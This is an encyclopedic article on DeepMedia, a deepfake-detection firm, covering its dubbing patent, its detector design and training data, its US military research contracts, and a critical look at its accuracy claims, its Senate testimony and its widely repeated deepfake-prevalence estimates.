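# DeepMedia: deepfake detection, US military contracts and disputed accuracy claims

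## From AI dubbing to deepfake detection, 2017 to 2023

DeepMedia, legally Deep Media, Inc., is a San Francisco Bay Area company that sells software for detecting AI-generated images, audio and video. Rijul Gupta and Emma Brown founded it in 2017. Its early dubbing tool made people in videos appear to speak languages they had never spoken. From 2022 the company drew more attention than its size would suggest. It won small research contracts from the US Air Force, journalists repeated its estimates of how common deepfakes are, and in April 2024 Gupta testified at a Senate hearing on fakes in elections. A month later the Washington Post reported that outside experts doubted the company's claim to detect fakes with 99 percent accuracy. Much of the public information about DeepMedia, including most of what follows on its technology, comes from its founders and staff.

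### How a detector reaches a verdict

A deepfake is an image, audio clip or video that someone has made or altered with AI so that it can pass as real. Gupta, in *Written Testimony of Rijul Gupta* (2024), limited the word to media that may harm or mislead the public, and left out AI-written text as a separate problem. (DeepMedia built text detectors all the same.)

Gupta named three techniques behind modern generators, the AI models that produce such media: generative adversarial networks (GANs), diffusion models and transformers. A GAN trains two neural networks against each other, according to a document published by the Senate Commerce Committee. The first makes images, the second classifies images as real or generated, and the mistakes of each help train the other. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it in small steps until a picture remains. A transformer relates each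 part of its input to the other parts, which helps keep a face or voice consistent from one moment to the next.

A detector takes in a piece of media and scores how likely it is to be AI-made. Ryan Ofman, a lead engineer at DeepMedia, described the training in Software Engineering Daily's *Episode 1695* (2024). Engineers give the model thousands of samples that they have already labelled real or fake. Its first guesses are random, but each guess is compared with the correct label, and over many rounds the model learns the features that separate the two groups. Ofman called this reinforcement learning, though learning from labelled examples is usually called supervised learning.

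Someone has to set a threshold to turn the score into a verdict. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and the operator labels everything above 0.5 fake. A clip that scores 0.7 is labelled fake, but it would pass as real if the operator raised the threshold to 0.8. Raising the threshold reduces false positives (real items labelled fake) and increases false negatives (fake items labelled real). Lowering it does the reverse.

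Accuracy is the share of all test items, real and fake, that the detector labels correctly. Suppose a detector is tested on 1,000 clips, 100 of them fake, and flags 90 of the fakes and 45 of the real clips. With 10 false negatives and 45 false positives, it has labeled 945 clips correctly, an accuracy of 94.5 percent. A detector that labeled every clip real would catch no fakes but still reach 90 percent on the same test. An accuracy figure is therefore hard to interpret without the base rate (the share of items that are fake) and separate counts of false positives and false negatives.

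At the hearing transcribed in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of AI* (2025), Gupta told senators that a detector must catch fakes without flagging real footage. He said DeepMedia's rates of false positives and false negatives were very low, but gave no figures for either. Ben Colman, the head of the rival firm Reality Defender, was more cautious. He said his company reports a probability, such as 95 or 62 percent, rather than a yes or no, and that a client can weigh it as one signal among many. According to Gupta, DeepMedia also supplies probability scores, so the two firms may differ less in method than in how firmly they present the result.

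### Three accounts of the founding

Both founders went to Yale. Gupta studied machine learning there. According to Deep Media's *Empowering Research with AI-Driven Media Forensics and Detection* (2023), a slide deck for a workshop at the US standards agency NIST, Gupta then built image-recognition and product-recommendation software for retailers such as Nike and Nordstrom. Brown has degrees in political science and in Russian and Eastern European studies. The deck credits her with knowing six languages and describes her linguistic work as essential to the company's translation products.

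The company has given different accounts of why it was founded. In 2022, Tech Brew's *Meet the company working with the Air Force to detect deepfakes* reported that Gupta and Brown started it so that Gupta could communicate in Hindi with his extended family. Two years later, Ofman told Software Engineering Daily that Gupta was prompted to found the company by seeing a video in which the comedian Jordan Peele voiced a fake Barack Obama. At the Senate hearing, Gupta said he had founded it in 2017 because "I knew deepfakes were coming", and that he had committed his life to solving the problem.

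The Obama story cannot be right as told, because BuzzFeed published that video in April 2018, after the founding year that Ofman gave in the same answer. The video may have pushed an existing company toward detection. The Hindi and Senate accounts could both be true, since anyone building a tool to fake speech in 2017 had reason to expect that others would do it too. But the early product fits the Hindi account better. In 2022, Tech Brew described detection as a second mission that the team took up in the years after its debut, and Ofman said that translation was part of how the company began. Even in the November 2023 slides, the company's summary of what it does lists synthetic audio and video for translation first and detection second.

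### DubSync

The tool that came out of this was DubSync. In 2022 it could make a speaker appear to talk in any of 10 languages. Gupta and Brown patented the underlying method: Gupta and Brown (2023), in *Audio and video translator*, are the named inventors on a US patent granted to Deep Media in January 2023. The international version of the application, *Audio and Video Translator* (2022), goes back to a provisional filing of May 2021 and sets out the steps:

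1. Software cleans the sound, separates the speakers and tracks the faces and lips in the picture.
2. It cuts the speech into segments, attaches a speaker to each, and records when each word or speech sound occurs.
3. It transcribes the words, in some versions into the international phonetic alphabet, and tags each segment for emotion and tone.
4. It translates the words and the tags together, so that the new sentence keeps roughly the pace and feeling of the old one. Some versions set a numerical limit: the phonetic strings may differ by no more than 20 percent in Hamming distance, a count of the positions at which two strings do not match.
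5. It generates the translated speech in a voice that resembles the speaker's, then alters the video so that the lips fit the new sounds.

A patent may cover more than the product could do, but Ofman's description of the last step is close to the patent's. The company's models learn which mouth shapes go with which sounds. The approach he favoured for translation regenerates only the mouth and puts it back into the original frame, so the eyes and the rest of the face can stay the same. The application lists "DeepFake systems" among its means, and by the definition above a good DubSync video is a deepfake, though one made for a harmless purpose.

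The business was small. Gupta expected revenue of $300,000 to $500,000 in 2022 with a team of about 20, or $15,000 to $25,000 per person. That would not cover full-time salaries for Bay Area engineers, so the company must have had other money or many part-time staff. It told Tech Brew that it was working with some of the biggest names in streaming but would not identify them. The slides a year later listed Lionsgate, Deluxe, Caracol and Netflix under "current" dubbing efforts, but did not indicate whether these were paid contracts or trials.

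### From one video to one verdict

The company began offering detection as a product in August 2023, when it opened its first public platform, DeepID. Tech Brew's *How this deepfake detection startup is working with the Pentagon* (2023) described it as a tool for detecting synthetic audio, video, text and images. The company had planned to release it by December 2022 or early 2023. Customers would pay to upload a file and receive a report on whether it was fake, which algorithm had made it and how the company had reached that conclusion. Gupta's 2022 description of the process and the 2023 slides agree on most of the steps.

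The software first splits a video into still frames and a soundtrack, then finds the faces and voices in them. In Tech Brew's example, a clip that seems to show President Biden, it has to locate his face, mark points such as the eyes, nose and mouth, and separate his voice from background noise before detection begins. Ofman said that the company takes hundreds of frames from each video so that its models can analyze how a face changes over time. In parallel, the software transcribes the speech and matches it to the person speaking. This helps analysts sort through many clips, but it is not in itself evidence that a clip is fake.

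Each face and voice then goes through several detectors. The slides name three for faces, three for voices and three for text, with different designs. For example, one face model combines a compact neural network with a vision transformer, and one voice model was first trained to predict missing pieces of speech. Ofman said there are so many because there is "no silver bullet detector". One model may do well on faces and another on the boundary between a person and the background. Checking sound and picture separately also matters because a forger can lay a cloned voice over genuine footage.

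The company also tries to identify which generator made a fake. In 2022 it did this with convolutional neural networks, which scan an image for local patterns. The method relies on traces that generators leave behind. Kevin Guo, who runs the competing firm Hive, described these traces in Biometric Update's *DoD awards contract for deepfake detection to Hive*. He said every image from a given generator carries a pattern that is invisible to the eye but that software can find if it checks the right place.

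Finally, the system combines the detectors' scores. DeepMedia's slides describe a proprietary algorithm that uses each detector's confidence and a set of tested rules of thumb to produce a report with a confidence level. The slides don't give the weights or the threshold, and either can change the result. For example, if three face detectors return 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, the plain average is 0.57, which counts as fake at a threshold of 0.5. If the third detector counts for 60 percent and the others for 20 percent each, the score is 0.42 and the clip passes as real. Combining detectors helps most when they make different mistakes. If all three were trained on the same material, they may well miss the same fakes, so their agreement would be weak evidence that a clip is real.

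### Training on its own fakes

DeepMedia trains its detectors on fakes from its own generators. Gupta told the Senate that the company was "both the cat and the mouse" because it keeps its generation technology in-house. He told Tech Brew in 2023 that competitors only react to what others release.

The practice makes sense because researchers' public collections of deepfakes age quickly. In 2022, Gupta gave the example of a fake video from that March in which President Zelensky told Ukrainian troops to surrender. He said no public dataset represented the algorithms used to make it. The public sets also contain too few Black and Latino faces and too many men, so a detector trained only on them could pass fakes of minorities as genuine. A company that makes its own fakes can fill such gaps. It can also label each clip accurately without extra work, because it knows which generator, language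 and speaker went into it. Gupta conceded that the balance was still imperfect.

The drawback follows from Guo's observation about patterns. If most of the fakes in training come from one maker, a detector can score well by learning that maker's marks, and then miss a fake from somewhere else. A buyer needs generalisation, meaning good results on fakes from sources and generators that were absent from the training data. In 2022, according to Tech Brew, the company won its Air Force grant by showing that its own detectors could catch its deepfakes while other existing tools could not. The demonstration showed that the other tools failed on unfamiliar material, but it was very little evidence of how good DeepMedia's detectors were, because they had the advantage of being tested on the company's own fakes. The informative test would have been to run them on fakes from a generator that was absent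 from their training data.

How much of the training data was home-made depends on the medium. Deep Media itemised its fakes in the 2023 slides as follows, with the sums added here:

| Medium | Fake samples by source | Sum | Total claimed elsewhere in the slides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice | DeepMedia's custom set 500,000; RVC 25,000; "wild" fakes 25,000; ElevenLabs 20,000; Bark 13,000; SoVits 10,000 | 593,000 | more than 1 million |
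| Video | DFDC 25,000; "wild" deepfakes 10,000; First Order Motion 7,000; FSGAN 6,000; FaceSwap 5,000; DeepFaceLab 4,500; DeeperForensics 3,000; CelebDF 3,000 | 63,500 | more than 100,000 |
| Text | GPT-4 150,000; Bard 50,000; social media bots 25,000; GPT-3 15,000; GPT-2 10,000 | 250,000 | more than 500,000 |

The company also claimed more than 2 million real voice samples, 50,000 real faces and 200,000 real texts. The itemised fakes fall well short of the claimed totals in all three media. The list may omit some sources, which would explain part of the gap, since the slides mention 10 voice generators and 15 video generators but itemise fewer.

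The concern that a detector will learn the traces particular to one maker's fakes is greatest for voices. DeepMedia's custom set supplies 84 percent of the itemised voice fakes and draws on only 25 speakers, with an average of 20,000 samples each. ElevenLabs, a widely used commercial voice-cloning service, accounts for about 3 percent. The video list is more varied and relies heavily on public material. Its largest entry is DFDC, the dataset from the Deepfake Detection Challenge and one of the collections Gupta had warned could become obsolete within a few years.

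The slides report the face detectors' results separately for the public datasets CelebDF, DeeperForensics, DFDC and FFIW. The first three are also in the training list. Even if the company held back separate clips for testing, those clips came from the same collections as the training material, so only the FFIW results are evidence of how the detectors handle an unfamiliar source.

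## Contracts with the US military and other government buyers, 2022 to 2026

The US military has paid DeepMedia mainly for research. Between late 2022 and early 2025 the company won four awards of known size, worth about $2.9 million in total. All four came under Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR), a programme through which federal agencies fund small firms' research in phases. DeepMedia also had a translation contract with the Defense Department and a collaboration with an Air Force laboratory, but their value is much less clear.

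### The awards in order

In April 2022 the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) announced that it was collaborating with DeepMedia, as *Air Force, DeepMedia Collaborating on Deepfake Detection Tech* (Leishman, 2022) reported on 25 April. AFRL's Information Directorate in Rome, New York, had found the company through Tech Connect, a website where firms can submit ideas to Air Force and Space Force scientists. The announcement promoted the website at least as much as the company and did not mention a contract or a sum. Tech Brew described the arrangement as a grant to build deepfake detectors for faces, voices and aerial imagery.

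The first awards with a stated value came that November. According to Defense Daily's *San Francisco-Based Firm Announces DoD SBIR Contracts for Deep Fake Detection*, DeepMedia said on 28 November that it had won two Air Force Phase I awards "worth $150,000" for detecting deepfakes. The wording does not make clear whether $150,000 was the value of each award or the total, but the total is more likely because DeepMedia valued a similar first-stage Air Force award at $75,000 in an email the following year.

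On 22 May 2023 the company announced a Phase II contract for $1.25 million. Its press release, AIwire's *DeepMedia Launches $1.25M Deepfake Detection Program with DOD* (2023), named AFWERX, the Air Force's innovation office, as the buyer. AFWERX is part of the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), so the $1.25 million AFRL contract in Tech Brew's 2023 article is the same award. In Fox Business' *Pentagon turns to AI to help detect deepfakes*, Gupta said the company was to build models that detect synthetic or altered faces and voices in every major language and across races, ages and genders, and then turn them into a platform that the Defense Department could adopt.

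The same article mentions an earlier Defense Department contract for a "universal translator" to speed up communication among allies, but gives no date or amount. That work used the company's dubbing technology.

The largest known award came from the Army. HigherGov's *W5170125C0059*, a copy of the federal contract record, lists a fixed-price Phase II contract for $1,499,979 that ran from 10 January 2025 to 10 July 2026. The Army received five bids and committed the full amount. This award is better documented than the earlier ones, which are known from company announcements and press reports. However, the record's only description of the work is "PHASE II AWARD". DeepMedia sells both detection and translation, so the Army could have been buying either.

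| Date | Buyer | Amount | Task | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2022 | AFRL | Not given | Detectors for faces, voices and aerial imagery | AFRL announcement; press |
| November 2022 | Air Force (two SBIR Phase I awards) | $150,000, probably in total | Deepfake detection | Company statement, reported in the press |
| Before July 2023 | Defense Department | Not given | Translation platform for allies | Press |
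| May 2023 | AFWERX (SBIR Phase II) | $1.25 million | Face and voice detection for Defense Department systems | Company press release |
| January 2025 | Army (SBIR Phase II) | $1,499,979 | Not stated | Copy of federal contract record |

### What an SBIR award shows

A Phase I award pays a firm to study whether its idea could work, and a Phase II award pays for a prototype. The U.S. Army's *Army awards $19M to small businesses to develop AI/ML technologies* gives a sense of the usual sums. In that round, Phase I contracts to study an idea's "merit and feasibility" were worth up to $250,000, and firms ready to build prototypes could get up to $1.7 million. An agency that wants the finished product buys it in Phase III, with money from outside the SBIR budget. None of DeepMedia's known awards is a Phase III contract.

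Reviewers choose the winners by reading proposals. According to the U.S. Army's instructions to applicants, these reviewers are engineers or scientists who look for the most promising technical approaches. A firm can write a convincing proposal for a detector that later performs badly, so an award does not certify that the software reaches any particular accuracy.

A Phase II award is somewhat stronger evidence than a Phase I award, because the agency has normally seen the first study's results before it commits more than a million dollars. DeepMedia's two announcements were less than six months apart, which left little time for testing. The $1.25 million also came through AFWERX's "open topic", where firms propose their own ideas instead of answering a stated need, and where Phase I is largely a search for an Air Force unit that wants the product. Moving on to Phase II suggests that DeepMedia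 found some demand, but it is weak evidence about error rates.

Fox Business quoted the contract's description as "Rapid and accurate deepfake detection to counter Russian and Chinese information warfare". Applicants normally write the titles of their own SBIR projects, so this wording is probably DeepMedia's and not an official assessment. The press release made a more modest claim, that the contract was "to investigate its potential to fill capability gaps" in the Air Force.

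### The demonstration behind the 2022 work

Tech Brew reported that DeepMedia won the AFRL work with a demonstration in which it detected its own fakes and other tools failed to. This account probably comes from the company. AFRL does not mention the demonstration in its announcement and says Tech Connect started the conversation.

If it happened as described, an Air Force laboratory had reason to be interested, since a hostile state could also build a generator whose output no detector had been trained on. It was also a good advertisement for DeepMedia's ability to make training data.

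The test could not show which detector was best, partly because DeepMedia's had been trained on the company's own fakes. Ranking the tools also requires knowing how often each one labelled real footage as fake. A program that labelled every clip fake would get a perfect score on a test containing only fakes, but it would be useless to an analyst. Tech Brew's account does not include the number of clips, the names of the rival tools or any count of false positives.

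### Five contracts and nearly $2 million

In May 2024 the Washington Post put the company's military business at five or more contracts. Best of AI's *Fooled by AI?* (2024), a short summary of the Post's article, gives the total as nearly $2 million since late 2022, including the $1.25 million Air Force deal. The two Phase I awards and the Phase II contract come to $1.4 million. That leaves at least two contracts, worth somewhat under $600,000 between them, that the Post counted and that the company's known announcements do not identify. (If the Phase I awards were worth $150,000 each, the gap shrinks to less than $450,000.)

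The translation contract may be one of the missing two, if the company signed it late enough to count. An Army Phase I award could be another, because the Army's 2025 contract was a Phase II. A Phase II usually follows a Phase I, although the Army lets some firms skip it.

A third candidate is a joint bid that Ofman (2023) proposed in *STTR Partnership*, a September email to a Purdue University research team. The proposed bid was for $75,000 from AFWERX under STTR, a sister programme of SBIR that requires a small firm to work with a research institution. Ofman offered to share DeepMedia's trained detectors and datasets. It is unclear whether Purdue agreed or the Air Force paid.

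Adding the Army's 2025 contract to the Post's figure brings the total to just under $3.5 million. That is very little for military procurement but was a lot for DeepMedia. The $1.25 million award alone was two and a half times the highest revenue Gupta had expected for all of 2022. Even spread over two years, it would have made the Air Force one of the company's most important customers.

### The $25 million agreement

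In the November 2023 slides, DeepMedia listed five government contracts, a Phase II SBIR award and a "$25M CRADA w/ AFRL" among its recent accomplishments. The news site Decrypt reported the CRADA as a $25 million deal. The Air Force cannot pay a company under a CRADA, but most readers would take Decrypt's description to mean that it had agreed to pay DeepMedia $25 million.

A CRADA is a cooperative research and development agreement between a federal laboratory and an outside partner. Under section 3710a of title 15 of the US Code, the laboratory may contribute staff, services, facilities, equipment and intellectual property, but it may not give money to the partner. The partner may contribute all of these as well as money. The statute also distinguishes a CRADA from a procurement contract.

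The $25 million must therefore be something other than income from AFRL. It is most likely an estimate of the value of both sides' contributions, such as researchers' time, computing and datasets. DeepMedia could hardly have promised that much in cash when its yearly revenue was at most $500,000. Valuing a dataset or a trained model is largely a matter of judgement, and the slides do not show how the company arrived at the figure. It should not be added to the contract total, and the Post's count of nearly $2 million excludes it.

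The CRADA may well exist even if it is missing from federal spending databases, which track money that agencies commit and would not normally list a CRADA. It may even be the collaboration that AFRL announced in April 2022, though no public document confirms this. AFRL wrote of "collaborating" and "partnering" and named no sum, and the Post started its count in late 2022, after the announcement. If the two are the same, Tech Brew was wrong to call it a "grant", and the work that DeepMedia won with its demonstration brought in no Air Force money by itself.

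### Which units use the software

At the Senate Judiciary Committee hearing in April 2024, according to the committee's transcript, Gupta said DeepMedia works "very closely" with the 16th Air Force, which is responsible for cyber and information warfare; NASIC, the Air Force's intelligence centre; and the US Army. He declined to give specifics, citing national security, but said "we are monitoring" for deepfake campaigns by China and other rivals. Gupta did not name any military customer or contract in his written testimony for the hearing.

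The known awards are consistent with part of this. The office that pays for an SBIR contract may not be the unit that tries out the product. AFWERX has generally asked Phase II applicants for a memorandum signed by an interested Air Force unit, and the 16th Air Force or NASIC could have signed one. The Army contract began nine months after the hearing, so Gupta's remark would have to refer to an earlier Army project. Any classified work would leave no public record.

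Gupta also told senators that DeepMedia delivers its results to "militaries at scale". Claims of serving whole militaries and monitoring foreign campaigns suggest a working service, which is harder to reconcile with the awards on record, since those paid for feasibility studies and prototypes. Press coverage was also unclear about whether the technology was in use. Fox Business reported in 2023 that the Defense Department was already using it to detect deepfakes, but in the same article Gupta described a contract to build the system.

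Gupta claimed to be part of SemaFor, a programme on detecting manipulated media run by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, but this is also uncertain. He mentioned it together with AI FORCE, an open research challenge that DARPA launched in 2024. A company can take part in an open challenge without winning a contract. Seven months earlier, Ofman had emailed the mailing list of Purdue's SemaFor team and introduced DeepMedia as a company that had been "keeping an eye on" the team's work. This suggests that DeepMedia was not part of the programme at the time, although it may have joined later.

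The announcements, testimony and contract record contain no mention of a deployed military tool or an independent evaluation. The closest thing to a public result is a set of synthetic faces in the 2023 slides, taken from a dataset that the company said it had generated for the Air Force. Gupta spoke of detectors for aerial imagery in 2022, but the nine detectors in the slides a year later cover only faces, voices and text. Some of this lack of public information is normal, because firms keep rights over the data they produce under SBIR and agencies have to protect it, but people outside the contracts still cannot tell how well the prototypes worked.

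### Other buyers, and the company since mid-2024

Evidence of government customers outside the US military is thin and comes from the company. In 2023 Gupta told Fox Business that the United Nations was using DeepMedia's technology for automatic translation and synthetic speech. The company also said that the Japanese government had invited it to discuss AI regulation, and that the talks covered using DubSync to communicate with military allies and DeepID to authenticate messages. Neither claim came with a contract or a price, and the second describes talks rather than a sale.

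DeepMedia stayed visible for some months after the Senate hearing. Its press page lists a June 2024 appearance alongside Adobe and Microsoft at a UN summit on AI in Geneva, and Gupta's analysis that month of whether an OpenAI voice matched Scarlett Johansson's. Edwards (2024) reported that Gupta published an article in October on the risk deepfakes pose to the military and other agencies. It ran on the website of Carahsoft, a large software reseller to the US government. DeepMedia was evidently still looking for government buyers, though the article doesn't establish that Carahsoft was selling its products.

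The Defense Department also gave a deepfake-detection contract to Hive, a competitor of DeepMedia. According to Biometric Update, the department chose Hive from among 36 firms. Whether DeepMedia was one of the other 35 is not public.

DeepMedia's latest known award is the Army contract of January 2025, which was due to end in July 2026. The latest dated trace of the company's business is an edit to that contract's record on 9 April 2025, so it is unclear whether DeepMedia delivered the prototype or whether the Army wanted more. The company's position in late 2026 is also unclear. The lack of later news is not good evidence that it has stopped trading, because a small contractor can work for a long time without publicity.

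## Estimates of how common deepfakes are, and the Senate testimony of April 2024

On 30 May 2023, eight days after DeepMedia announced its $1.25 million Air Force contract, Reuters published the company's estimate that people would share about 500,000 deepfakes that year. Governments, security firms and academics have repeated the number ever since, often without naming DeepMedia.

### The 500,000 estimate

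In *Deepfaking it*, a Reuters report on AI in the 2024 US presidential race, Ulmer and Tong (2023) cited DeepMedia's estimate that "about 500,000 video and voice deepfakes will be shared on social media sites" worldwide in 2023. This was a forecast, made with seven months of the year left. The company also said there had been three times as many video deepfakes and eight times as many voice deepfakes so far that year as in the same period of 2022. It said the cost of cloning a voice had fallen from $10,000 to a few dollars since late 2022, which may explain why voice deepfakes grew faster.

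The Reuters article does not describe DeepMedia's method, including which platforms the company looked at and how many posts it checked. It is also unclear whether a video that 1,000 people reposted counts once or 1,000 times. The figure was probably an extrapolation. The training data that DeepMedia listed that November included only 35,000 "wild" voice and video fakes, so the company had apparently not collected anything close to half a million.

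The method matters because deepfakes are such a small share of what people post that even a good detector will flag more real clips than fake ones. Suppose a company scans a million clips, of which 1,000 are fake, with a detector that is right 99 percent of the time on both kinds. It catches 990 fakes and wrongly flags 9,990 real clips. Counting all 10,980 flagged clips as deepfakes would overstate the true number about elevenfold. A careful analyst would subtract the expected false positives, but would need to know the false positive rate very precisely. If the rate is off by a tenth of a percentage point, the estimate shifts by about 1,000 clips, as many as there are fakes in the sample.

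### The hearing

Gupta testified about how common deepfakes are before the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law on 16 April 2024. Three months earlier, a robocall with a cloned voice of President Biden had told New Hampshire voters to stay home from the state's primary. David Scanlan, the New Hampshire secretary of state, was one of the four witnesses. The other three ran companies that offer deepfake detection: Gupta, Ben Colman of Reality Defender, and Zohaib Ahmed of Resemble AI, which also makes synthetic voices.

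The panel therefore had no independent researcher who tests detectors, and three of its members stood to gain from rules requiring detection. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript, Colman asked for regulations that would make the platforms "use us". Gupta asked Congress to fund the military and intelligence agencies properly so they could adopt the technology.

Gupta repeated his definition of a deepfake, which covers only media that could harm or mislead. This definition is sensible for a law, but it makes deepfakes harder to count, because a detector can estimate whether a face is synthetic but a person has to judge whether the clip could harm or mislead anyone.

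He then showed slides, the first of which charted the spread of deepfakes and their cost to society. Others showed clips with the software's results already on them: a genuine voice recording drawn as a yellow and blue graph of the sound, a genuine video with tracking points on the face, and political fakes. Gupta called one fake "the highest quality deepfake made to date". He said that its makers had used generators that were not publicly available and that DeepMedia had detected it.

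This was a presentation of earlier results on clips that DeepMedia had chosen, not a live test. Like the company's reported 2022 demonstration, it could not show how often the software fails. Ahmed and Colman also played clips and asked the audience to guess which were real. That suited their purpose better, because they only wanted to show that people are easy to fool.

The hearing gave DeepMedia publicity, but no senator asked how any of the companies had measured its error rates. Ahmed said his detector was 98 percent accurate and Gupta said his company's error rates were very low, and the senators went on to ask about criminal penalties, platform liability, labels and voter education. Senator Klobuchar's written question to Gupta after the hearing was about watermarks.

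### Ninety percent by 2030

Gupta also told senators that the synthetic share of content on online platforms was "approaching as much as 90 percent by 2030". He named no source, and the forecast does not appear in his written testimony. In 2022 Europol, the European Union's police agency, had already repeated a similar estimate that 90 percent of online content could be synthetic by 2026. Gupta may have used a version of that estimate with a later date, but nothing he said confirms it.

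Gupta offered the 90 percent figure as a measure of "the scale of these harms", but it covers all synthetic content, harmful or not. An advertisement with an AI-made background would count towards it, though the advertisement need not mislead anyone and would not be a deepfake by Gupta's own definition. The share of synthetic content could rise steeply just because it is cheap to make. Gupta put the cost of AI video at about ten cents a minute and expected it to fall to one cent. Senators could not infer from such a rise how much deception to expect.

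Later in the hearing, Gupta said that for every deepfake people see on a platform, "there are hundreds more" that filters had already stopped. If "hundreds" means at least 200, platforms would have been catching more than 99 percent of attempts. Combined with DeepMedia's estimate for 2023, it would also mean that people tried to post at least 100 million deepfakes that year. Gupta cited no platform data for this. The claim also fits badly with the rest of the discussion, in which Senator Blumenthal complained that big technology companies were doing a poor job and Gupta agreed that they needed to use his technology more.

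### Defense in depth

Blumenthal and Senator Hawley had proposed an independent body to license AI models and test them before release. Gupta called this a good start but wanted the rules to cover online platforms as well as the companies that build generators. He also wanted the rules to combine five technical measures, an approach he called "defense in depth". He argued that each measure misses some fakes, but the next may catch them.

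Deep Media's reply to Klobuchar, *Questions for the Record* (2024), discusses the weaknesses of three of the measures. The last two rows of the table come from the hearing, except for the weakness of poisoning, which follows from how poisoning works.

| Measure | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | A record of how someone made the file travels with it | Anyone can alter or strip it, and some genuine files have none |
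| Watermarking | The generator or camera embeds a signal in the picture or sound | Compression can destroy it, and forgers can train software to remove it |
| Cryptographic hashing | Software computes a fingerprint of the file and looks it up in a trusted database | Even slight compression changes the fingerprint |
| Detection | A model scores how likely the media is to be AI-made | Not enough by itself, according to Gupta |
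| Poisoning | Software alters a photo before upload so that generators produce garbage from it | It cannot protect photos that are already online |

Poisoning came up when Hawley asked about teenage boys who had used "nudification" apps on photos of their classmates. Gupta pointed out that people often share such images through encrypted services like WhatsApp, where no platform can scan them. He explained that detectors like the one he sells can't help there, but Instagram could poison the original photos when users upload them.

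The company's written reply was less balanced, describing the faults of metadata, watermarks and hashes at some length but naming none for detection. It correctly distinguished hashes from watermarks, though, while Gupta had described hashing in his spoken account as a kind of invisible watermark. A watermark is part of the picture and may survive some editing, whereas a hash is a number computed from the file and stored elsewhere.

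Colman objected that relying on watermarks and hashes means assuming "everybody's going to follow the same rules". He said criminals and hostile states would use open-source generators that add no watermark, or would forge watermarks, giving viewers a false sense of security. His company therefore ignores watermarks and judges only the media itself.

He was right about determined attackers, but many people who make fakes are not determined. Ahmed observed that they mostly use ordinary websites and phone apps without writing code. The New Hampshire robocall, made by a street magician, supports Ahmed's point. Blumenthal understood that the voice came from software by ElevenLabs, a commercial company that a law could require to watermark its output. Mandatory watermarks would therefore catch some careless forgers, but detectors would still be needed for the rest. Gupta did not really disagree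 with Colman, having already told the senators that watermarking "doesn't solve that much of a problem" by itself.

Gupta described deepfake fraud as a negative externality, a cost that falls on people who had no part in making or spreading the fake. He warned against copying China's state-led approach, but he wanted the law to move that cost back onto the industry. Such a law would also create customers for detection companies, as Gupta more or less acknowledged when he said that the AI industry could then grow safely "and we can all get rich".

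### Two claims about elections

In his written testimony, Gupta expected "major problems arising from Deepfakes in the next 3-6 months", or between mid-July and mid-October 2024. He reasoned that research advances take six to 12 months to reach ordinary users, that companies had just invested heavily, and that election seasons were drawing in malicious actors.

*A Nonpartisan Study of Deepfake Activity and Engagement* (Postiglione, Gortner and colleagues, 2026) documents 231 confirmed deepfake images, videos and audio clips collected from social media between May and December 2024. Deepfake activity spiked before key election events, which fits Gupta's reasoning about election seasons. The study counted only fakes that the researchers found and could confirm, so the real number was higher.

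Deepfakes may not have caused major problems. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* argues that political misinformation is not an AI problem and that technology neither causes nor cures it. Sam Stockwell of the Alan Turing Institute said after Britain's July 2024 election that there was no evidence that AI had affected the result, according to PoliticsHome. Scanlan told the senators that New Hampshire had record turnout in the primary despite the robocall, although he agreed that nobody could know how many people the call had kept at home.

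Gupta's forecast was therefore right about the activity, but these sources do not support his prediction of "major problems", at least for elections. He never defined the phrase, so it could cover other harms. Colman told the hearing that 98 percent of all deepfakes are pornographic, citing a House committee. But he also said the flood of sexual deepfakes had begun six months earlier, so it does little to confirm a prediction about the months ahead.

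The second claim is in the company's reply to Klobuchar, which refers, without giving a source, to "recent discoveries confirming China and Iran's Deepfake influence" on the 2020 election. In May 2024 CNN reported, citing officials briefed on the intelligence, that Chinese and Iranian operatives had prepared deepfakes before the 2020 vote but never released them publicly. If DeepMedia meant this report, it overstated the findings, because voters could not have been influenced by fakes they never saw. The report is evidence that both countries could make deepfakes and considered using them.

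### From 500,000 to 8 million

In February 2025, *Innovating to detect deepfakes and protect the public*, a UK government case study on its detection work, repeated the figure of 500,000 deepfakes for 2023 and gave "a projected eight million" for 2025. Biometric Update's *UK government declares deepfakes ‘greatest challenge of the online age’* quoted the case study's sentence in full.

A year later, the UK government had dropped the word "projected". Its press release of 5 February 2026, *Government leads global fight against deepfake threats*, said that 8 million deepfakes "are estimated to have been shared" in 2025. Two weeks later, the government's *Science-led collaboration against deepfakes* stated as fact that "around eight million deepfakes were shared". The number is the same in all three publications, and none gives a method or new data that would justify the firmer wording.

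They do not name DeepMedia either, but the company is the most likely source of the 500,000 figure because the number and the year match its forecast. If so, the comparison has a second flaw, because DeepMedia's estimate covered video and voice, while the British press release and the later case study define deepfakes to include images, which are easier to make. Some of the apparent growth could come from counting more kinds of media.

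The 8 million then acquired several different authors:

- DeepStrike, a security testing firm, put "8M projected files in 2025" on its statistics page.
- Lyu (2025), in *2026 will be the year you get fooled by a deepfake*, an article that Fortune republished, credited DeepStrike with both figures and added that annual growth was "nearing 900%". Siwei Lyu is a computer scientist who runs a media forensics laboratory at the University at Buffalo, and the university reprinted the passage in Lyu (2026).
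- Cyprus Mail's *Britain to work with Microsoft to build deepfake detection system* (2026) attributed the figures to the British government.
- Bright Defense's *150+ Deepfake Statistics* (2026) credited both to "DeepMedia via Reuters", although the Reuters article contains no figure for 2025.

Colman used the number too. Colman, in *1,500% Surge in Deepfakes*, called the British projection small compared with what his own company observes.

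DeepStrike's *Deepfake Statistics 2026* (Khalil, 2025), a page updated in November 2026, explains that earlier versions had only reported the British figure and that other writers had mistaken DeepStrike for its source. A reader who saw the number in Fortune, on a vendor's page and in a government release could easily have taken these for three independent estimates that agreed.

The annual growth rate of 900 percent is wrong. An increase from 500,000 to 8 million in two years is sixteenfold, which is equivalent to quadrupling each year, or annual growth of 300 percent. Growth of 900 percent means ten times as many each year, which would have produced 5 million deepfakes in 2024 and 50 million in 2025. Khalil makes the same correction. Colman's figure of 1,500 percent is correct for the two years together.

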